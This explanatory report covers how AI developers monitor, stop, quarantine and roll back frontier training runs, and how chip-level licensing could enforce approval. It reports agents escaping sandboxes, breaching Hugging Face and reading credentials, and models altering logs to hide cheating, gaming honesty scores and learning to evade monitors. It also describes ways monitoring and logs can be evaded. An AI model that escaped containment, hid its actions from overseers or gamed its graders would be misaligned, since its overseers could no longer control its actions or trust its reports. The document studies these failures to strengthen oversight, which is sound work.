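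1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
2. A second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before it decides whether to alert a person.

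OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI samples by session, the chance that at least one case reaches the second stage is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n such sessions. That is 5% after one session, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45. Random sampling can therefore reveal a recurring blind spot but will usually miss a single theft.

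OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the second stage without using the probes. The reviewing model checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage still depends on the model. It includes every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra, and "most" workloads for models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. That is a large improvement on July, but the remaining exceptions deserve attention because the Hugging Face agents were working in a kind of test that the old monitoring had left out.

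Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like an approval gate, this rule requires staff to justify continuing. If the responders on 27 June had followed it, the outcome would have been different, since the activity they found was real.

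OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of 20%, though this varies a lot between workloads. The reinforcement learning run in the earlier example used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate its attempts, so monitoring would add 4 × 10²³ FLOP. On 10,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, this would add about 28 hours to a ten-day run.

Before the three July disclosures, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other internal agent work, the company relies on offline monitoring, which examines activity later.

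Blocking is harder during reinforcement learning because the model learns from the result. If every blocked attempt earns a low score, training reinforces whatever behaviour avoids the block, which may be honest work or misconduct that the classifier can't detect. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid rewarding evasion.

Both companies' monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so they would be much less useful if that reasoning became harder to read. OpenAI now checks for this change during training.

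### Testing a monitor on a past incident

OpenAI claimed in August that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later said it had replayed the recorded activity with the new safeguards on. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

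The result is encouraging, but a replay is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so success in the replay is little evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar behaviour. The recorded agents also couldn't respond to the monitor, whereas agents in a live run might change course after a blocked action. And a replay of one bad week doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary weeks.

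The replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. The responders on 27 June received a real alert and let the run continue. Diario TI adds that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. A stronger test would mix incidents the monitor's designers had never seen with a large amount of normal work.

OpenAI made a second claim of this kind in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This may well be true, but the tests involved in the incident deliberately ran without those safeguards to find out what the models could do. Future tests of this kind will need another form of protection.

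Some protections can work without hiding a model's abilities. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. Anthropic asks outside testers to write the permitted targets and actions into every prompt, and to check beforehand that each task has a solution. In the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But instructions work by influencing what the model is inclined to do, so they can reduce the number of attempts but cannot replace the sandbox.

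In September 2026, a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This live incident is much better evidence of fast detection than the replay, although it is a single case and the account is OpenAI's own. The attempt to stop the run went less well than the detection.

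### How many alerts people can check

A monitor that pages people has to be accurate, because serious misbehaviour is rare and ordinary sessions are numerous. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day and its monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 false alerts at half an hour each would take 500 staff hours, or the eight-hour shifts of about 63 people, every day.

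Suppose also that ten sessions a day contain something serious, and the monitor catches nine of them. Then fewer than one alert in 100 is real. A tired reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every serious case.

Further automated stages reduce this load. The table assumes that each added stage dismisses 95% of the remaining false alarms but also mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real cases.

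| Automated stages | False alerts a day | Staff hours they take | Serious cases that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 500 | 9 of 10 |
| Two | 50 | 25 | 8.6 of 10 |
| Three | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.1 of 10 |

In this example, staged monitoring saves nearly all of the staff time but misses about one additional serious case in every ten. It could miss more in practice, because the stages may use similar models with the same blind spots, and an agent that can mislead one may mislead the next. A company can estimate how many cases it misses by planting known examples of misbehaviour among normal sessions and counting how many reach a person.

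Human reviewers at the last stage also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Having a second person check a random sample of dismissed warnings could also catch such errors, though it would add to reviewers' workload.

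### Keeping the record complete

Monitors and investigators depend on logs. In OpenAI's tests, some models tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message records to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the observed attempts affected the logs that OpenAI's monitors and graders ultimately saw.

A company has to keep its logs in write-once storage and keep the monitor's credentials outside the cluster it watches. Otherwise agents could read them, as they read credentials on 19 July. A hash chain further protects the logs. The logging program hashes each entry together with the previous hash, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ), so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An outside party that receives the latest hash every few minutes can detect any rewriting of the entries it covers.

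A hash chain proves that nobody changed the log's entries, but it can't reveal an action that was never logged. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found a weakness of this kind during a pilot review in 2026. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The case illustrates Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked. One partial remedy is to compare the monitor's records with a separate system's, such as a count of the requests the chips served, and investigate any difference.

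### Who can stop a run, and how fast

In the September incident, the alert came quickly, but the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The company had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier, but the rule relied on people to pause the run.

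OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to let many people stop a run, because a mistaken halt wastes some computing time, while a missed one can expose other companies' systems. A single responder on duty should be able to act without asking the managers who want the result, but a restart can wait for more people to approve it. OpenAI is also building tools that end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't answer, and its long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

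Control Room, the permission service for model output that OpenAI announced on 9 November, provides a way to stop a run. Each research job has its own identifier, and a person or a monitor can send a stop instruction for that job. Every inference engine, the software that runs a model, then rejects the job's requests for any model.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their job code, while all the research relies on only a few versions of the engine, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The stop works even if the job's own code is faulty or doesn't respond to the instruction. OpenAI also searches continuously for jobs running outside the system, because the stop would not reach an unregistered job.

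The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The engines cause this delay by caching recent permissions to avoid checking every request again. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but it is already a small part of the total time. In September, an instant stop would have made little difference without a faster decision to stop. If the monitor's alert had triggered the stop directly, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes to act.

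CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job may keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, losing only the ability to get more output from the model. A program the agent has already started might therefore go on copying files. A complete stop would also have to shut down the sandbox and cut its network connections. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent performance results, or figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

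The Insider reported in November that Control Room already failed closed for research on frontier models and would do so for other research within days. The drawback is that everyone's research stops whenever the service is down, which is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month for a service that works 99.9% of the time. Someone could also attack the service to disrupt the company. But if it failed open, anyone who could crash it would remove the control from every job at once, which seems worse.

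A run should halt if the monitor watching its agents stops sending regular signals that it is working. Otherwise, a lack of alerts could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor is broken.

### Quarantining weights and rolling back

Stopping a job leaves the model intact. Anyone with access to its checkpoints can restart it, and researchers may already have used them to train other models. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face incident. It moved the model's family of checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their old locations and began replacing the encryption keys. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference involving the model and its derivatives.

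Staff reported on 23 July that every job using that family of models had shut down. Six days later they found another checkpoint still in use, with little traffic. A company that wants to be able to quarantine a model needs, before anything goes wrong, a list of every copy and every model derived from it.

If a model develops a harmful habit partway through training, the developer can roll back to a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it undid three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to raise its honesty score by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from the earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks so the model would not relearn these habits.

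A rollback is the most direct way to undo unapproved capability growth, because the developer returns to weights saved before the growth occurred. It requires a stored checkpoint and a good estimate of when the problem began. If a team saves a checkpoint every six hours and notices an unwanted behavior 48 hours after it appeared, it loses between 48 and 54 hours of work. In the example run on 10,000 chips, rolling back three days discards 720,000 chip-hours, or 29% of the budget. Each day of delay therefore gives the team more reason to explain the problem away. Rollback also can't retrieve anything an agent has already sent out, or erase what it has written elsewhere in the cluster for a later version to find.

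### Recertifying the training tasks

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders a model trains on, faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had built up over time.

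In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Teams rebuilt the software, wrote a common specification for tasks and rewards, and tested the existing environments. They flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run. This amounts to a small approval gate for training material, applied before a model learns anything from a faulty task.

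To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations with no real systems behind them, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and try to evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is a good reason to check environments, but it can't show how much harm a few leftover faults cause, because it concentrated the faults far more than normal training would.

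OpenAI saw a related pattern in its records of one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during the run, and some earned rewards. A monitor that tracked this rate could have triggered a pause before the model reached the July tests. OpenAI now sets thresholds of this kind to determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next one.

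### The pauses of 2026 and the conditions for restarting

Both companies stopped some of their work between July and September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* confirms that Anthropic wanted the time to harden its sandboxes and install real-time monitoring.

| What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Resumed with tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
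| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Started after smaller runs and tests |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests, longer for external ones | Resumed under new rules for isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for review or a new classifier |
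| OpenAI's training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's September pause has ended. Before resuming training, the company set teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment, according to its account in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

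The tests were worth the delay because they found ways out that had survived the first overhaul. But they set a modest standard for restarting. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. The September escape came only 23 days after the largest run restarted.

Pausing a run is expensive. If 10,000 chips stood idle for 11 days, the developer would lose 2.64 million chip-hours, slightly more than the whole example run. Because that loss creates pressure to restart, the developer shouldn't wait until a pause to set the conditions for restarting. It could write them into the original approval. They might require that staff have identified the cause, that someone outside the training team has tested the repair, and that every affected checkpoint is accounted for. If the run resumes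 with different code or tasks, it also needs new signatures from the people who can veto it.

After the July incident, OpenAI adopted part of this approach. It decided on each workload separately and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. But in every case in the table, the company that had stopped the work also decided when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood announced their findings three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training. A restart gate would have required those findings, and a check of the repairs, before 1 October.

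## Building the permission check into AI chips

The controls described so far run on systems that the developer or a cloud provider operates. A check built into the chip would stay with the chip even if it were moved or sold.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions that report on or restrict a chip's use. The closest to an approval gate is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working after a set amount of use or a set date unless it receives a new signed licence.

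### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design in which the chip contains the authority's public key and a counter for the use it has left. The exchange runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the counter stands at zero and the chip can't do its main work.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes this number to the authority.
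3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce. If both are correct, it adds a set allowance to the counter.
5. Each operation lowers the counter. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until another licence arrives.

The nonce prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. It has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a repeat is practically impossible. The chip stores no secret that would help anyone forge a licence, because the private key stays with the authority. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no permanent connection, and the messages can travel by any route, even on a disk.

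The chip stops when it lacks permission to run, so nobody has to send it a command. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip whose location is unknown and whose holder has shielded and disconnected it.

A licence can also have an end date. Dates are easier to plan around than a budget of operations, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. A budget needs no clock, but an owner could leave chips idle and save the allowance for a later run. Setting both limits would prevent this. Petrie's counter also discourages saving because it loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off, but a power cut then leaves a whole cluster waiting for new licences.

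### How much work a licence lets through

The example cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the authority issues a seven-day licence and immediately afterwards decides to refuse any more, the cluster can still perform 604,800 × 4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before it stops. That is less than a quarter of the run but more than twice the EU's threshold.

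Shorter licences allow less unapproved computation, but they also leave less time to fix a broken connection or a fault at the licensing service. The figures in the table apply if the cluster renews its licences when half the time is left and each renewal restores the full period.

| Licence length | Most work after a refusal (FLOP) | Longest outage that is always survivable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 30 minutes |
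| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 15 days |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 45 days |

A 30-day licence would let the entire run finish, while an hourly one would stop the cluster whenever the service was down for an evening. Each idle day would waste 2.4 million chip-hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which seems right for large pretraining runs.

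Reinforcement learning is harder to restrain this way. The earlier example run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 25 hours on this cluster, so even a daily licence would cover nearly all of it. An authority could issue smaller budgets to clusters used for reinforcement learning, but this would interrupt them more often. It could also have chips slow down when the allowance runs out. At a tenth of normal speed, the 25-hour run would take more than ten days, while a small service on the same chips could keep running.

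People can't sign these licences one at a time, because each chip in Petrie's design contains thousands of checks that each need their own licence. With 10,000 checks on each of 100,000 chips and daily renewal, the authority would issue a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 a second. People would instead approve a run once, and an automated service would issue licences until that approval ended. Human control would then depend on this service as much as on the chips, since the run could continue without approval if the service kept signing.

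A basic licence also permits the use of a chip without specifying the job. A company with good reason to hold licences for serving customers could use the same chips for an unapproved training run. The authority could stop renewing the licences once it found out, but it would need separate proof of what the chips had computed.

### Other designs for the check

A linking limit restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips that constantly share results, while a finished model can usually run on a much smaller group. If no more than 256 of the example chips could work together, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 31 years. The chips don't need weekly permission from an authority, so an outage can't halt anyone's work. But the limit allows any number of small runs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026)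 lists methods of training across scattered machines among the main threats to such controls.

Workload approval makes the chip check the job itself. The chip could compare the program's hash with a signed manifest, as the scheduler did in the earlier design, or require a licence only for certain kinds of computation and let ordinary jobs run freely. It is difficult to tell these jobs apart when users want to disguise them. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who try to make training look like something else. A 5% error rate would also be a problem, because the chips would block 500 out of 10,000 harmless jobs a day.

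Requiring signatures from several parties can strengthen any of these designs. For example, the chip could accept a licence only if three of five keyholders have signed it. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has a 0.12% chance of getting the three needed, compared with 5% if there is only one key. If each keyholder is also independently unreachable 5% of the time, too few will be available for 0.12% of requests. Requiring all five signatures would make theft of enough keys almost impossible but would block 23% of requests. Checking the signatures confirms that enough parties agreed, but doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

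*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could report on the work or enforce rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and could also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

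The rules are software, so one device could support many kinds of gate:

- It could limit the total compute that goes into a model, or require a current licence above a certain amount.
- It could encrypt the weights so that only approved devices can use them.
- It could require several countries to approve a large new training run.
- It could run capability tests during training and refuse to continue if the model scored above a threshold.

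The last of these comes closest to an approval gate on capability growth, because the chips themselves would halt the run based on the model's measured ability. But a developer could train a model to underperform on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call making the tests robust to this a very difficult open problem.

To keep the rules current, the processor could require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if one was missed. The example cluster could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so three-month updates would be too infrequent on their own. The authority would need either to issue shorter licences as well or to shorten the update interval, which the design permits.

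Petrie's own proposal, embedded off-switches, spreads the check across the chip instead of relying on one processor. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, each verify their own licences and control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If many blocks lack a licence, the chip's calculations come out wrong, so bypassing only a few blocks would not correct them.

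| Design | What it can tell apart | What someone has to build | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Chips with and without permission, and how much they have computed | A protected counter, a signature check and a licensing service | Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D" |
| Linking limit | Large connected groups and small ones | Protected limits on the connections between chips | Petrie and colleagues list it as a possible minimal rule for their devices |
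| Workload approval | Different kinds of job | A way to inspect jobs and rules for recognising them | Ansari rates classification as deployable with cooperative users, and "near-term" against evasive ones |
| Several signatures | Whether enough parties agreed | Separate keys and a procedure for absences | The cryptography is in wide use, but its use for chip licences is a proposal |
| Flexible guarantees | Compute, test scores, location or the destination of weights, depending on the rules | A guarantee processor, an enclosure and a secure supply chain | Its designers are confident that some variant is feasible, and Ansari rates its metering as "requires R&D" |
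| Embedded off-switches | The same as offline licensing | New chips with thousands of security blocks | Ansari rates their metering as "requires R&D" |

On Ansari's scale, "requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A developer planning a run in 2027 can't rely on these mechanisms. Until the chips are widespread, the scheduler and the other gates inside the cluster will have to enforce the permission check.

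### What today's chips can do

Some of the parts already exist. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory access and the traffic between chips. With additional logic, a licence could set maximum values for them. This would be the cheapest way to start, but he considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because the manufacturer built the counters for debugging and software can access them. He suggests using them for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and developing enclosed processors for cases that need more assurance.

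Current chips can also help to show where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

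Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors chips in data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia. The service works with three generations of chips. On the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also provides attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

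An authority could use this information to decide whether to issue a licence, but Fleet Intelligence only reads data and can't stop a chip from running without one.

### Chips that are already installed

Nobody can add thousands of circuits to a finished chip, so embedded off-switches would apply only to future chips. A guarantee processor is a separate component and might fit around existing hardware, but engineers would have to rebuild each server inside an enclosure.

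Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is easier to change. In earlier work Petrie proposed a firmware lock that uses the security hardware already on chips, which he considers the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch. The lock would be more vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack, because an attacker might need to defeat only one component. The owner would also have to install the update, which a company that wants to prove its good faith might do but a smuggler would not. An authority could pressure reluctant owners by making later security updates or technical support conditional on installing the lock.

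New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. If the world's total computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would supply only an eighth of the capacity after three years. But their number matters more than their share, because a group that gathered 100,000 unlocked chips could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally good model in about 26 hours.

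Old chips therefore need other controls, such as a register of owners, checks by cloud providers and inspections. Records alone may be unreliable. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government for one customer, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, fell about 50,000 chips short. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling to China and says it complies with export law. The discrepancy doesn't show where any chip went. But at the speed assumed here, 50,000 chips could finish the example run in 58 days, so an authority could not safely lose track of that many.

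### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. The final text had not yet come out, and Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

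The version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to impose the requirement. Acceptable mechanisms include regular on-site audits, written confirmation from a reliable company that it still has the chips, and signal-based location checks. The department could vary the mechanism by region and company, and could waive the requirement if it unduly burdened American competitiveness.

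Several limits in this text matter for an approval gate. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on use outside a permitted area), or physical hardware changes for location checks. It also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips in the United States, which leaves out American AI companies' domestic clusters. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed little by December.

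The June text would require the department to assess, within two years and then annually for three more, methods of preventing tampering and unauthorised use. The department could then require stronger mechanisms. But the declared purpose is to detect diversion, and the law would not let the department switch off a chip it learned had gone missing.

Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips or equipment before the inspectors arrive. Her point would also apply to inspections under an approval gate.

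Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This is much closer to offline licensing, but the bill does not exist yet, and it would also have to define the conditions for getting a licence. If licences depended only on who owned the chip, they would keep chips away from smugglers, but an approved owner could still train anything.

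### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia resisted these ideas for a long time. According to former staffers, whose account Freedom Bunker relays, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not build what the bill required. It said that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that people could easily fake the results. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026).

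Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of the company's reaction in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this." He said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to government export limits a notable shift. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as the single cluster in the worked example. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia gave no deadline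 and did not explain how it would verify locations in audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

The announcement makes it much harder to argue that tracking is impossible. It does not commit Nvidia to making chips that need permission to keep running, and in August 2025 the company's chief security officer had argued against building kill switches into chips.

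### Objections to locks on chips

He argued that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers". An attacker who controlled the licensing service could stop hospitals, banks and laboratories along with AI developers, and someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, using separate keys for separate batches of chips, and issuing licences that last long enough for engineers to restore contact, by satellite or by carrying disks if necessary. His design has no remote "off" command, so an attacker would have to block renewals for days to shut chips down. These measures address the fear of a sudden shutdown well, but they are less reassuring about design errors, because a flaw in the check itself would be present in every chip and might be impossible to repair.

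The legitimate keyholders could also abuse their power. A government could refuse licences to a critic or threaten to switch off another country's data centres in a trade dispute. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly a government can cut off access even without such a tool. If several countries held keys, none could grant a licence alone, but a group large enough to block a licence could still threaten to do so. Petrie and colleagues also consider workloads that the chips would always allow, whatever the keyholders wanted. This might protect a hospital's diagnostic software, provided nobody could disguise a training run as a permitted job. Foreign buyers would probably want both protections before they accepted the chips.

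Privacy depends on how much information the gate requires. A basic licence request reveals that a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. A location check reveals more, and workload approval may require access to confidential code and data. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to release only summary claims, such as that a model's training stayed below a set number of operations. The owner would still have to trust a processor that can read everything passing in and out of the chip, so the researchers want its design to be open source and auditable. An authority that only enforces a compute limit does not need most of this information.

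The designs differ most in how they handle physical tampering. An owner has the chip in hand and as much time as the project allows. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret group that has about $1 billion and tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Defending against a state is a more ambitious goal. Suppose an attacker must disable 5,000 blocks on a chip and has a 99.9% chance of disabling each one without causing damage. The chance of unlocking the whole chip is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a 99.99% success rate per block would raise that chance to 61%, and a single flaw shared by all the blocks would make their number irrelevant. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs on one chip.

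Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident, as in nuclear site inspections, rather than impossible. This is a more realistic goal against a state, and it works if inspectors visit and violations have consequences. But if the check is meant to stop a single dangerous training run, discovering the tampering afterwards may be too late.

The embedded blocks appear to need little silicon, about 0.5% of a chip. Design time, testing and the licensing service would probably cost more than the silicon. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic. Simple tracking is cheaper, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signal-based location checks to be the least expensive of the Chip Security Act's options.

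Customers may still prefer chips without locks, and a foreign competitor could advertise that its chips have none. SIA warned that hasty rules could undermine global trust in American chips. Governments could counter this by offering buyers something in return for accepting the locks. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed a sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners, who worried that the new export rules would slow business with honest customers in Malaysia. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval to buy chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act likewise asks the department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

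Export rules can also apply to chip factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, chip manufacturers have needed an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. A government could make permission checks a condition of approval, although the existing rule is unrelated to them. A rival designer that relied on the same factories would then face the same requirement. This works only while few companies can make the most advanced chips. Ansari warns that this period is ending and may be over by the time the locks are developed.

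The same November rule removed one incentive to develop them by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required data centres in many countries to adopt extensive security measures to run export-controlled frontier models. Petrie and colleagues had expected such export controls and demand for better protection of weights to lead to funding for much of the technology. Companies still want to protect their models, which gives chipmakers a reason to guard against theft but not to let an outside authority stop a chip's owner from using it.

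## Checking that a run matches what was approved

A valid licence shows that chips were allowed to run, but not what they ran. To find out whether a run matched its signed manifest, a verifier has to check the code, data, amount of compute and resulting weights. The verifier could be a regulator, an auditor or, under a treaty, another government. No developer will want to hand over its code and weights, so the check also has to protect trade secrets.

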